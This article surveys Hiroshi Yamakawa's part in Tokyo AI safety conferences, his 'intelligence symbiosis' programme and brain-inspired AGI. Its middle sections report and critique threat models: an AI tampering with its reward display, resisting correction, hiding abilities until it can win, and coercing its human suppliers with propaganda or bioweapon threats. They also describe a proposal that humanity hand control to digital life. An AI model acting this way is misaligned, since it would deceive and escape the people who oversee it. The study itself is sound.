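# Hiroshi Yamakawa at TAIS 2024 and other AI alignment events in Tokyo

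## Who Yamakawa is and what is recorded of his part in the Tokyo conferences

Hiroshi Yamakawa is a Japanese artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who works on AI modelled on the human brain. He has argued that people should prepare to live alongside AI systems they may be unable to control. He chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit that promotes brain-like AI, and is a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit founded in 2023. In March 2023, Tokyo hosted the Japan Alignment Conference (JAC 2023), where Japanese researchers met colleagues from Britain and the United States to discuss the safety of advanced AI. Tokyo then hosted two Technical AI Safety conferences, TAIS 2024 and TAIS 2025. The JAC 2023 agenda lists Yamakawa, but his part in the two later conferences is much harder to establish.

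The discussions used a few key terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human intelligence in nearly every field. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the paper *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (roughly, "Human-brain-type AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) described a sequence in which autonomous AGI arrives in the near future, superintelligence develops out of it, people find superintelligence hard to control, and human survival comes into question.

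"Alignment" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at Keio University and the research institute RIKEN who chairs ALIGN, gave two definitions in a talk in June 2024. In one, from a British government report, an AI system's goals and behaviour should match its developer's values and intentions. In the other, from the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, autonomous systems should reliably act in everyone's collective interest. Takahashi (2024), in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, called work on today's systems alignment "in the narrow sense" and wanted the field to also cover the control of more capable future systems and how a whole society of people, AI and AGI could hold together. That last question is the closest to Yamakawa's subject, though many researchers elsewhere would not call it alignment.

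### Career

Yamakawa took a master's degree in physics at the University of Tokyo in 1989 and a doctorate in engineering there in 1992. He then joined Fujitsu Laboratories, the computer maker's research arm. According to his own profile on the forum LessWrong, he founded the Dwango AI Laboratory at the Japanese internet company Dwango in 2014 and remained a director until March 2019. The profile lists his specialities as brain-inspired AGI, concept formation, neurocomputing and technology for aggregating opinions.

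Yamakawa co-founded WBAI in 2015. A biography by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, names him as a founder of two other early AGI groups in Japan, the Whole Brain Architecture Seminar and a special interest group on AGI. In *Understanding AGI*, an interview with the institute in October 2017, he gave WBAI's vision as "to create a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity". Its mission was to develop brain-like AI in the open, so that a human-friendly AGI would become a public good and not the property of one company.

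That interview came more than five years before JAC 2023, so Yamakawa did not get the theme of harmony between people and AI from the foreign researchers who came to Tokyo. The early wording has limited significance, though, because a "human-friendly" AGI that everybody shares is still something people own and use, and WBAI's statement of aims leaves open what should happen if that changes.

Yamakawa is a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Engineering, with visiting posts at RIKEN and elsewhere, and a former chief editor for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Much of his published work at the university is close to neuroscience. *Brain-Inspired Intelligence*, a publication list from the laboratory where he works, includes a learning model based on the hippocampal formation (a brain region important for memory) and databases of brain-wiring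 descriptions extracted from the scientific literature.

Through ALIGN, Yamakawa is connected to several people who also appear at the conferences. In slides from June 2024, Takahashi listed himself as ALIGN's chair, Ryota Kanai as co-founder, and Yamakawa, Ippei Fujisawa and Yusuke Hayashi as directors. Kanai runs Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience, and Takahashi also listed WBAI as one of his own affiliations. Since 1 January 2026, Yamakawa has also chaired a new ALIGN branch for work on people and AI living as partners, which he announced in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026).

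### The Japan Alignment Conference, March 2023

JAC 2023 took place on 11 and 12 March 2023 at the Kudan Tokyo conference centre. Kanai's Araya hosted it with Conjecture, a London AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for much of it with a grant. Conjecture and Araya wrote on the event's website that AI safety research in Japan and the West had developed mostly separately, and that they wanted to bring the two groups together. The public announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, described a slightly lopsided exchange in which Japanese researchers would learn about the problem of controlling AI and about current alignment research, while Western researchers would get "exposure to a different set of AI safety thoughts from Japan".

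The first day was mainly for teaching. Leahy opened it, Kanai and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn held a public conversation about AI safety in Japan and the West, and an introduction to alignment came next. The second morning belonged to the participants, who could offer talks of their own. Yamakawa appears here, with a talk under the title "Life revolution and Digital sapience". The website's list for the same session has these other entries:

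- Kanai on consciousness and intelligence
- Rob Long, a philosopher, on whether AI could be sentient
- Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, on active inference (a theory that explains perception and action alike as ways of reducing errors of prediction) and, in a second talk, on how technical and social alignment problems affect each other
- Siméon Campos on the governance of AGI
- Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, on the arguments for expecting misaligned AI
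- a talk on the relevance of embodiment, with no speaker's name

Four of the eight titles, including Yamakawa's, concern what kind of mind or body an AI might have, so his subject was not unusual for that session, though it may have been in the wider field. The other four are closer to typical alignment research.

*JAC2023 Agenda*, a more detailed version of the programme, allots 15 to 30 minutes to each "lightning talk", including discussion, in one room, with free conversation in the room next door. The session lasted two and three-quarter hours. If all eight talks went ahead, each speaker had about 20 minutes on average, including questions, which left little time to defend an idea after outlining it.

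A programme shows only what the organisers planned, and these plans changed. The website lists Adam Shimi as introducing alignment on the first day, but the detailed agenda lists Beren Millidge in that slot. The detailed agenda also includes a question session with Leahy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, which is missing from the website. University of Tokyo's *AI General*, another of the laboratory's publication lists, also records "Life revolution and Digital sapience" as a contribution to the conference by Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the university and a prominent figure in Japanese AI. This entry by the speaker's own laboratory makes it very likely that Yamakawa's talk went ahead.

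The laboratory also credits Yamakawa with another contribution to the conference, "Whole Brain Architecture Approach for AGI development", this time as sole author. Neither version of the programme lists that title. The most likely place for it is a half-hour slot on the first morning, when Japanese participants presented their research directions. The agenda gives no names for that slot, so this is a guess based on the subject and timing, but nothing else in the programme fits as well.

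If the guess is right, the whole-brain talk was streamed live, because the organisers planned to stream the first morning from 9:30 to 12:30. The second day's talk fell outside the stream. Conjecture did not expect to publish recordings afterwards either. In *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* (2023), it described poor microphones and cameras and regretted that it had not planned for recordings worth sharing. Only the title, the date and two authors' names remain from "Life revolution and Digital sapience". Yamakawa later wrote papers about digital life and its future, which are a fair guide to his interests at the time but not a record of what he said in Kudan.

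### TAIS 2024

Thirteen months later a different pair of organisations tried a different kind of meeting. AI Safety Tokyo, a local group for people interested in the field, and Noeon Research, a company that also paid for speakers' travel, held TAIS 2024 on 5 and 6 April 2024 at the Plaza Heisei in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay. JAC 2023 had been an invited workshop with a good deal of group discussion. TAIS 2024 was an open academic conference in the form of a lecture series, with 18 talks on six research agendas:

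- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations go on inside a trained neural network
- developmental interpretability, which studies how those inner structures form during training
- scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check themselves
- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it should reason
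- causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to find out what a system has reason to do
- artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software and other artificial systems

The organisers wanted to show Japanese newcomers how technical safety research works in practice and to let established researchers trade ideas. They also hoped to build a good reputation abroad and, in time, a "Schelling conference", the one event that people in a field attend because they expect everyone else to. *Announcing TAIS 2024* promised access to Japanese specialists "who are often overlooked outside of Japan", and listed their fields as singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn), collective and emergent behaviour, artificial life and consciousness. The list does not include brain-inspired AGI, although artificial life and consciousness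 border on it.

Yamakawa was linked to the event through ALIGN. *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* (2024), issued by the organisers, lists ALIGN as a collaborator on TAIS 2024, along with Reaktor Japan and the AI Industry Foundation. How much ALIGN did is unclear, since collaboration can mean anything from finding speakers to lending a logo. When Takahashi reviewed ALIGN's progress that June, the slide covered webinars, study groups and a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence, but not TAIS.

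There is no known programme entry, abstract or recording of a TAIS 2024 talk by Yamakawa. The organisers' account of the conference names nine of its 19 speakers, not including him, but he could be among the other ten. The nine were not a random selection. Only one, Manuel Baltieri of Araya, came from a Tokyo organisation, while the others include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Noah Siegel of DeepMind and Hoagy Cunningham of Anthropic. The organisers were writing in English for readers abroad, so they had good reason to put the foreign guests first and were more likely to leave out a Japanese speaker than most others.

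The University of Tokyo's lists are somewhat stronger evidence against a talk by Yamakawa at TAIS. They include both of his contributions to JAC 2023, so the laboratory does record conference talks of this kind, but neither list has an entry for TAIS. For 2024 they show him as an author of three papers at the International Conference on Robot Ethics and Standards, where ALIGN hosted a session at the end of July, and of an article in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* on living in symbiosis with superintelligence. Lists like these are seldom complete, but the robot ethics conference is still a better place than TAIS to look for what Yamakawa presented in public that year.

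He could also have come to TAIS without giving a lecture. Of 25 submissions, the organisers judged 19 relevant, offered talks to five and invited the other 14 to a poster session, where seven people presented. ALIGN's directors also had an obvious reason to attend, but none of this is evidence that Yamakawa was there.

### TAIS 2025 and after

The next conference was smaller. In October 2024 the organisers called for papers on philosophy and governance as well as technical safety, aiming to build up safety research in Japan, and planned the conference for 19 April. TAIS 2025 was instead held on 12 April 2025, as a free half-day workshop at Tokyo Midtown Tower. The agenda that TAIS (2025) posted for registration consists mostly of two long workshops. Kanai, representing both Araya and ALIGN, led the first, on global workspace theory (an account of consciousness in which information becomes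 conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once). Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI led the second, on the risks of advanced AI and how to secure it.

Yamakawa is not on this agenda. The only entry that could be his is "Talk 1", which has no speaker or title and shared the opening half hour with a welcome and the sponsors. Nothing connects him with it, and ALIGN already had a place on the programme through Kanai's workshop.

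On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa published an Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, a short statement in favour of people and AI flourishing together. A month later, a first dialogue was held in Tokyo's Roppongi district for people who were interested in the manifesto but had not signed it. This meeting is much better documented, because the AI Alignment Network published a summary by the organising staff, *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*.

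| Event | Date and place | Yamakawa's documented role | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAC 2023 | 11–12 March 2023, Kudan | Talk on day 2, "Life revolution and Digital sapience"; second contribution, "Whole Brain Architecture Approach for AGI development" | Two versions of the agenda; entries in his laboratory's publication lists |
| TAIS 2024 | 5–6 April 2024, Odaiba | None in person; ALIGN was a collaborating organisation | Organisers' account with nine speakers' names; talk recordings on their video channel |
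| TAIS 2025 | 12 April 2025, Tokyo Midtown Tower | None | Agenda with one unnamed talk |
| First Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue | 15 July 2025, Roppongi | Author of the manifesto under discussion | Written report by the organising staff |

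## Coexistence with a superintelligence that people cannot control

The audience in Roppongi in July 2025 heard the latest version of an argument that Yamakawa had been developing for more than two years. It has four steps:

1. Superintelligence is coming, perhaps within years.
2. People will probably not keep control of it.
3. It may still come to treat people well.
4. Research should therefore prepare for living with it, alongside the work on controlling it.

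Yamakawa had the first two steps by March 2023. With only those, he reached a much starker conclusion than he did later, that humanity should step down. He first argued for the third step in November 2023, and in June 2024 he turned the fourth into a proposal for a research field.

### The life revolution, March 2023

*Life revolution scenario*, a preprint by Yamakawa and Matsuo dated 7 March 2023, proposed that people hand over their place as the dominant users of technology to a society of digital life forms. These are self-sustaining artificial entities that exist as information and act in the physical world. The preprint uses both terms in the title of Yamakawa's JAC 2023 talk, planned for five days later, and is the best available guide to the talk's subject.

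The two authors started from a goal that they thought all life could share, the "survival of information". They said they knew of no better candidate, but did not claim to have proved that life has this goal. If the information is what counts, humans have no special claim to be the ones carrying it.

Their case against human rule rests on how living things multiply. Animals and plants keep producing near-copies of themselves as long as resources last. For example (the numbers are not from the preprint), a population that uses 1% of a fixed resource and doubles each generation will use 64% after six generations and need 128% after seven. Over a third of the resource is therefore still unused one generation before the shortage. Halving everyone's consumption would delay the shortage by only one generation.

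Yamakawa and Matsuo argued that restraint does not spread in such a world, because greedier rivals overwhelm the groups that hold back. They also argued that conflict arises because people and animals favour those who resemble them and cannot reliably read each other's intentions, so suspicion leads to more suspicion. Self-preservation is another source of conflict in their account. Since nobody can restart a dead individual, every intelligent one has a strong reason to stay alive, whether or not the rest of life needs it. The resulting fights once did limited damage, but a single fight with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could destroy the living world, and technology is giving more and more people access to such means.

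Using a diagram technique from the study of hazards and failures, the authors broke this problem into 17 parts and matched each with a digital solution. The main differences they saw in a digital society were these:

- An individual can save its state, shut down and restart. Most can lie dormant, and the society starts them on demand instead of multiplying without limit.
- A new individual can have whatever design suits its task, and need not resemble a parent.
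- Fast, reliable communication leaves less room for suspicion.
- Ample computing power lets each individual work out how its own goals fit a common one.

The last point depends on what they called a distributed goal management system. Each individual derives its goals from the common goal, shares them, settles conflicts with others and monitors whether the others keep to theirs. An individual convinced of everyone else's good intentions has no need to arm itself.

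The promised peace depends more on this goal system than on being digital. Software can copy itself far faster than any animal, so a digital population without a common goal could run through its seven doublings very quickly if it had enough hardware. Getting many powerful AIs to adopt one goal and keep it is also an alignment problem. The biological half of the argument is weaker than it looks, too. The authors conceded in a footnote that some species raise fewer offspring when space is short, and human birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries, including Japan. Their point about weapons still holds, since a shrinking population can still fight a nuclear war. Yamakawa returned to the subject in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, posted in August 2024. He accepted that even a digital society could destroy itself, and claimed stability only for a properly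 designed one.

Yamakawa and Matsuo hoped for a "soft landing" for humanity. At first, people and the digital society would both benefit, because people could still do some intellectual work that machines could not. Once computers fully reproduced human intelligence, people might stay useful for physical work until better robots arrived. After that, people would benefit from the digital society without giving anything back, and Yamakawa and Matsuo saw no guarantee that it would keep whatever friendly values it had started with. Humanity's influence would then depend on "digital sapiences", digital agents that carry on human patterns of culture, mind and body and can speak for people at machine speed.

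The authors said the scenario might be "the next best option" if humanity could not stop fighting, wasting resources or losing ground to AI. They admitted that readers might feel uneasy about its last stage, in which human-like patterns in a digital society are all that remains of humanity. They compared this stage to "Descendants", one of the physicist Max Tegmark's possible futures with AI, in which people give way to AI and regard it as their worthy heir. Eight months later, Yamakawa classed a very similar outcome as bad.

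### Why people might lose control

The theory behind the second step draws heavily on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system could have making paper clips as its only final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A paper-clip maker and a system for curing diseases would both be more likely to succeed if they kept running, gathered resources, avoided interference and improved themselves. Together, the theses imply that intelligence alone will not make a system kind, and that a capable system may resist correction whatever its purpose.

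Yamakawa and Matsuo went further and expected digital life forms with friendly goals to drift towards caring mainly about their own survival. In their example, a camera reads a number off a display to set an AI's reward, and the AI covers the display with a piece of paper showing a better number. This illustrates well how a system can defeat the purpose of its reward, but it does not show survival displacing other goals. Instrumental convergence does not show that either, because an agent that wants to survive in order to help people still wants to help people and has a reason to protect that goal from change. The drift needs another cause, such as competition in which systems that put survival first outlast the rest.

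Yamakawa made a fuller case in *Investigating Alternative Futures*, published in Japanese on 24 November 2023. It is a flowchart of possible futures. Its first questions, which concern human choices, are whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people can stop the race. On the first, he noted a growing belief that AGI could arrive as early as 2030, with superintelligence following within months or years. He thought stopping the race would be very hard, because a company or country that slows down risks being overtaken.

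Yamakawa considered whether people could control the result through technical methods, such as off switches and training on human feedback, or through international governance. He also considered AI's dependence on the people who run chip factories and supply materials, which he thought might last for decades. Drawing on an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, he listed ways an AI could exploit those people: offering economic benefits to one country or company, spreading propaganda, or threatening them with biological weapons. An AI in this position might also hide its abilities until it was sure of winning.

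Much of this case rests on analogy and on the lack of a solution so far. Yamakawa compared people controlling superintelligence to a less intelligent animal controlling people, but the makers of an AI design it and choose what it learns, which no animal did for people. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Hayashi, the ALIGN director, presented a proof at the dialogue in July 2025, from a paper with Takahashi, that the most intelligent AI possible in theory maximises its "empowerment", the range of actions open to it. Hayashi concluded that such an AI would depart from human instructions and pursue its own objectives. The proof concerns an idealised agent, and it is not yet known how closely real systems will resemble it.

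Even a one-in-five chance of losing control of a superintelligence would be reason enough to think about what comes next and prepare for it.

### Why an uncontrolled superintelligence might be kind

The remaining questions in the flowchart concern what a superintelligence would choose once people had lost control. Only one of the four outcomes is good for people:

| Is it benevolent towards life? | Does it reduce suffering by reducing life? | Outcome |
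|---|---|---|
| No | (does not arise) | Disaster: it ignores people or eliminates them |
| Yes | No | It protects life, including people, and manages the world |
| Yes | Yes, but it keeps itself going | People die out gently; AI remains |
| Yes | Yes, and it ends its own existence too | All life comes to a gentle end |

The lower two rows come from an idea by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who imagined a benevolent AI concluding that the kindest policy is to let no new lives begin. The third row resembles the dignified exit in the life revolution paper. For Yamakawa's purposes, a benevolent AI must therefore also think that life is worth living despite its pains.

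Yamakawa drew his argument for benevolence from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. An agent that acts for purposes needs things such as life, freedom and knowledge in order to act at all, so it claims a right to them. It then recognises that it makes this claim simply as an agent with purposes, so consistency requires it to respect the same claim by every other such agent. Yamakawa reasoned that a superintelligence with its own needs and purposes could follow the same steps and arrive at something like human ethics.

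The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. A superintelligence could want its freedom and take it without ever thinking in terms of rights, in which case consistency would require nothing of it. An agent far stronger than everyone else has no practical need to make claims that others will accept. Yamakawa also noted that a software personality can move between machines and copy itself, which changes what death, equality and privacy mean, so digital ethics could develop differently from human ethics. He wrote that there was no established theory on whether advanced AI would be benevolent.

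Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, directly addressed the orthogonality thesis. By universal altruism he meant an ethic that values all sentient beings, whether or not they are useful to the superintelligence. He accepted that intelligence may not produce this ethic, and considered two ways it might develop, through a superintelligence's need to survive within a society and through its own exploration of values. He judged the prospect "realistic and promising". The first route seems to require a society of rough equals, where cooperation is advantageous, and even then the AIs might be altruistic only toward each other. The second requires that free inquiry into values tends to lead to altruism. The orthogonality thesis allows for this in a particular AI but gives no reason to expect it.

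Later in 2024 he shifted from asking whether this would happen to asking how people could make it more likely. *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics* (Yamakawa and Hayashi, 2024) describes "superintelligent ethics induction", in which people would try to influence the ethics that a superintelligence forms for itself instead of imposing human values on it. Researchers would use social and economic simulations to find out which interventions help. For this to work, people must still have influence while those ethics are forming, and the simulations must resemble a society that nobody has yet seen.

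The next version was the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, which is that advanced AI may, under certain conditions, converge on benevolent values. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) gave a practical reason for adopting it, arguing that human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible. This is a reason to act on the hypothesis but not evidence that it is true. It is also overstated, because efforts to prevent superintelligence or keep control of it would matter more if convergence were impossible.

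In a longer essay, *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, Yamakawa called the hypothesis "not proven". He wrote that the conditions concern the AI's environment, initial design and algorithms, and that further research would have to clarify them. Until it does, nobody can test the hypothesis, because a hostile AI would show only that the conditions had not been met.

The essay is more useful on the dangerous period before any convergence. Yamakawa distinguished two reasons an AI might have for preserving people: ethics and self-interest. Self-interest would protect people early on, while AI needs them for power, maintenance and new hardware. That protection would weaken as AI becomes independent, and its ethics may not have matured by then. To speed up AI's ethical development, he proposed "emergent machine ethics", in which AIs develop cooperative rules by interacting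 with each other and their surroundings. In the meantime, he wanted moderate alignment, monitoring and fewer human conflicts. He argued that overly tight constraints would give an AI a reason to escape them, while overly loose ones would let rogue systems multiply. He would keep a few fixed limits, such as a ban on large-scale harm, and let the rest of the AI's ethics evolve. He left open how those limits would hold in a system that rewrites its own ethics, which is close to the original problem of control.

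### From a research field to a manifesto

Yamakawa drew the four steps together in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, posted on 20 June 2024. He proposed Post-Singularity Symbiosis as a research field on how people could survive and do well if they cannot control superintelligence. The "singularity" is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and comes to dominate events. He presented the field as a precaution whose results might go unused, since superintelligence might take more than a century to arrive, people might halt it, or somebody might find a way to control it.

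He divided the work into three areas:

- **Analysis:** what a superintelligence would want, what might make a society of them unstable, and at what stage people would cease to be useful to it.
- **Guidance:** how to influence it, including through simulations of how altruism arises.
- **Human enhancement:** how people's values, institutions and sense of purpose could adapt.

*Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* includes some ideas that fit poorly with symbiosis. Yamakawa suggested considering electromagnetic weapons against a superintelligence, or bluffing that humanity has kill switches. The stated aim was to make the superintelligence more robust against attack, and he warned that such measures could destroy trust. A follow-up paper, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), widened the goal to include the well-being of AI as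 well as people. The field's first workshop took place in March 2025 at a large AI conference in Pennsylvania.

The "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement" (NAIA), proposed in the 2025 papers, was an organisation that would carry out this programme. It would audit AI systems, adjust their permissions as risks changed and act as a point of contact that advanced AIs trusted more than any other human body. Selected AIs would advise it. Yamakawa described it as a concept that still needed research, prototypes and legal work.

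Yamakawa launched the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto on 13 June 2025 at Interop Tokyo, an event at the Makuhari Messe convention centre. Its signatories endorse one sentence, which describes symbiosis between diverse intelligences, each protecting the others' well-being, as humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future. The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), lists nine early signatories, including Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher whose work Yamakawa had cited to argue that no foolproof method of control exists. By the second dialogue, the number of signatories had reached nearly 200, according to Yamakawa in *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*. An NDTV opinion column, *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, responded to the idea with "Well, kumbaya", but credited Yamakawa with taking the dangers seriously.

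A commenter under the announcement objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would itself require solving the alignment or control problem, because otherwise the AI could, and eventually would, do something catastrophic. Another commenter replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control, does not assume that the two sides would be equal, and looks for ways to keep some human flourishing if control fails. This commenter added that planning might help avoid vast suffering if a superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned.

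The manifesto's wording does not fully support the reply's charitable reading. The sentence people are asked to sign does not mention equality, but the announcement advocates "equal coexistence with AI", and it does not call for more work on control, which it warns may become ineffective. The objection is right on the basic point that an AI that could harm people but reliably chooses not to is already aligned with them in the way that matters most, however it acquired its values. Ethics induction and emergent machine ethics are therefore better understood as unusual approaches to alignment than as alternatives to it. The reply's best point concerns partial failure. Treaties, trust and habits of cooperation could make a large difference if a superintelligence cares about people somewhat or needs them for a few decades, but they will not help for long if it does not care about people at all.

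Yamakawa, in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, lists four dialogues on the manifesto, at least one of which did not take place in a Tokyo venue:

| Dialogue | Date | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 July 2025 | Roppongi, Tokyo, and online | Understanding, agreement and support |
| Second | 22 July 2025 | Same venue, and online | Building an AI immune system |
| Third | 22 August 2025 | Online only | Challenges in emergent machine ethics |
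| Fourth | 23 December 2025 | Not known | Not known |

At the first event, according to the AI Alignment Network, Yamakawa described governance passing from people to joint control and then to AI, so the handover of 2023 was still part of the plan. When someone asked what people could offer AI in return, he answered that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over long periods. This is a weak basis for a lasting partnership, since an AI could study those qualities without keeping eight billion people in comfort.

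The "immune system" discussed in the second dialogue is a decentralised network for detecting harmful AI activity and quickly isolating it or shutting it down. The panel discussed reflexes that could act within ten seconds. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data science company bitgrit, asked who decides what counts as deviant when AIs hold diverse beliefs. Yamakawa replied that disputes about facts should settle as evidence builds up, while disputes about values need rules that let different value systems coexist. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 3rd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (2025) lists the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi and the AI researcher Taichiro Endo as speakers on how such ethics might emerge.

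Yamakawa titled his talk for a workshop in Tokyo on 12 December 2025 "AI Safety: Control or Symbiosis". The title separates control from symbiosis more sharply than his proposals did, since they had always included monitoring and shutdown.

ALIGN established its Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter on 1 January 2026 as a permanent body for this work, and Yamakawa presented it as a continuation of Post-Singularity Symbiosis and NAIA. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026) lists 13 councillors besides him, including specialists in legal philosophy, the sociology of risk and computational neuroscience. The chapter launched without a settled mission statement, and on 1 March 2026 it announced a relaunched website and a logo.

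## Brain-inspired AGI as a go-between for people and superintelligence

If people are to live as partners with a superintelligence, each side will have to understand the other well enough to trust it. Yamakawa hopes an AGI built like a human brain could help with this. WBAI has promoted that kind of AGI since 2015. In 2021 Yamakawa presented brain-like design mainly as a faster way to reach AGI, but by 2024 he was also presenting it as a way to reduce the danger from superintelligence.

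### Designing software from the brain's architecture

In *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), Yamakawa described the aim as a human-like AGI made "by learning from the architecture of the entire brain". Engineers can combine learning programs in too many ways to try them all, so the approach narrows the search by copying the layout of the brain, which already has general intelligence. It rests on the hypothesis that the brain works like a set of learning machines with definable functions, and that engineers can get similar abilities by building a counterpart to each machine and connecting them in the same pattern.

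This is a looser copy than whole brain emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain's internal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. WBAI copies the pattern of connections between groups of neurons, and programmers can use whatever method works inside each group. The smallest unit is the "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of one type in one place, whose output Yamakawa treats as a single variable in a program.

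Few people know enough about both neuroscience and software to design a whole system this way. WBAI therefore divides the work using the Brain Reference Architecture (BRA), its standard format for describing brain structure and function as a software design specification. People who know neuroscience write the specification, and programmers build to it. Yamakawa and researchers at Ritsumeikan University have built working software from the anatomy of one region, the hippocampal formation, which mammals rely on to know where they are.

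Designers start with the anatomy, drawing a diagram of brain circuits and the connections between them, with the direction of each connection and, where known, the number of nerve fibres. For the hippocampal formation, the diagram includes the hippocampus and the medial and lateral parts of the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. According to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023), designers use data from humans and apes for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) but mainly from rodents for the regions beneath it.

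Designers then decide what the region as a whole does, divide that job among its circuits in as many ways as the wiring allows, and reject any division that contradicts what scientists know about the brain, behaviour or evolution. Taniguchi (2025), in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, gave the hippocampal formation two overall jobs: working out one's own position and sorting places into categories. In rodents, certain cells in the medial entorhinal cortex fire at particular locations, and researchers believe they help an animal track its position from its own movements. The model therefore assigns position tracking to the medial entorhinal cortex, and its hippocampus combines the result with information from the lateral entorhinal cortex. These assignments are only hypotheses. WBAI tells designers to keep every version that survives, even contradictory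 ones, because work on neighbouring regions may later need one of them.

The third step is to record all this as standard data in a spreadsheet, with separate sheets for references, circuits, connections and functions. Each component has an entry for what it must do, how it does it and what its output means. *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) gives "estimated current position" as an example of an output. A language model helps to assess the explanations, reviewers check the data, and WBAI publishes what they accept.

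Finally, programmers build the software. Several learning programs connected together are hard to control, so the programmers start with simple rule-based stand-ins and replace them one at a time. The hippocampal software runs on a robot. Taniguchi reported that it estimated the robot's location better than conventional models did, and that it solved the "kidnapped robot problem", in which a robot has to figure out where it is after somebody moves it without warning.

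The result is useful, but the software is not a faithful copy of the region. The statistical models the team uses cannot contain loops, so designers have to move some of the brain's connections to the next time step. The robot also uses a standard map-making technique from robotics, and finding one's position is a small part of what a brain does. To get from such parts to general intelligence, Yamakawa plans to merge programs written for different tasks wherever their components correspond to the same brain region.

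### Easier to understand, easier to get on with

In *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, Yamakawa (2024) wrote that brain-like systems have "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility" and could "bridge the gap" to more advanced AI. In another text that year, he described this bridge as a mediator between people and superintelligence. These are three different claims: that people could see how such a system works, that they would find it easy to get on with, and that it could mediate. The first two qualities don't guarantee each other, since a system could be transparent but hostile. Even a system with both might have no influence over a superintelligence.

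Yamakawa argues that a program is more transparent if each of its parts corresponds to part of the brain, because knowledge of the brain then helps to explain what the program is doing. He calls this "brain-based interpretability" and extends it to states such as pain and empathy. His 2021 example was the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions. A dopamine signal there corresponds to a program's prediction error, the gap between the outcome it predicted and the one it got. An engineer who sees that signal jump knows that the outcome differed from the program's prediction.

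Human brains, however, are themselves hard to interpret. Yamakawa acknowledged that neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few regions, and that activity in most circuits mixes many kinds of information. Some functions in a BRA specification are therefore educated guesses. Wrong guesses about the brain are a minor problem for understanding the program, because its designers still know what they meant each part to do, but a serious problem for recognising pain or empathy in it, because that inference depends on being right about the brain.

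Training adds another difficulty, since learning components often behave differently from their design. Yamakawa proposes to keep comparing the software with the specification. Engineers would check whether its structure matches the anatomy, whether each component does its assigned job at the right moment, and whether its activity resembles recordings from real neurons. They could also disable a part and see whether the system fails the way a patient with a brain injury does. These are good tests of whether a component does its job but much weaker tests of intentions, because a planning component could pass all of them while planning something harmful.

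WBAI's safety work on this is at an early stage. In *Invitation to Submit*, Yamakawa, Taniguchi and Nakashima (2025) asked for papers on interpretability, ethical alignment and safety for a session at ICONIP, a neural network conference in Okinawa. The *ICONIP2025 Program Booklet* (2025) lists three papers for the one-hour session on 20 November. The most relevant, by the three organisers and a colleague, is about detecting anomalies in a hippocampus-inspired model in a way people can interpret. Detecting faults in a model that tracks position is a sensible start, but it is far from reading an AGI's intentions.

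Some researchers outside WBAI also think that brain science could make AI safer. RealKM (2026) summarised a paper by Mineault and colleagues, who consider neuroscience an underused resource for technical AI safety. According to an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, neuroscientists have decades of practice analysing complex biological networks, and researchers now use similar methods on artificial ones. This gives Yamakawa only limited support, because if those methods work on ordinary AI, people can have much of the benefit without building a brain-like AGI.

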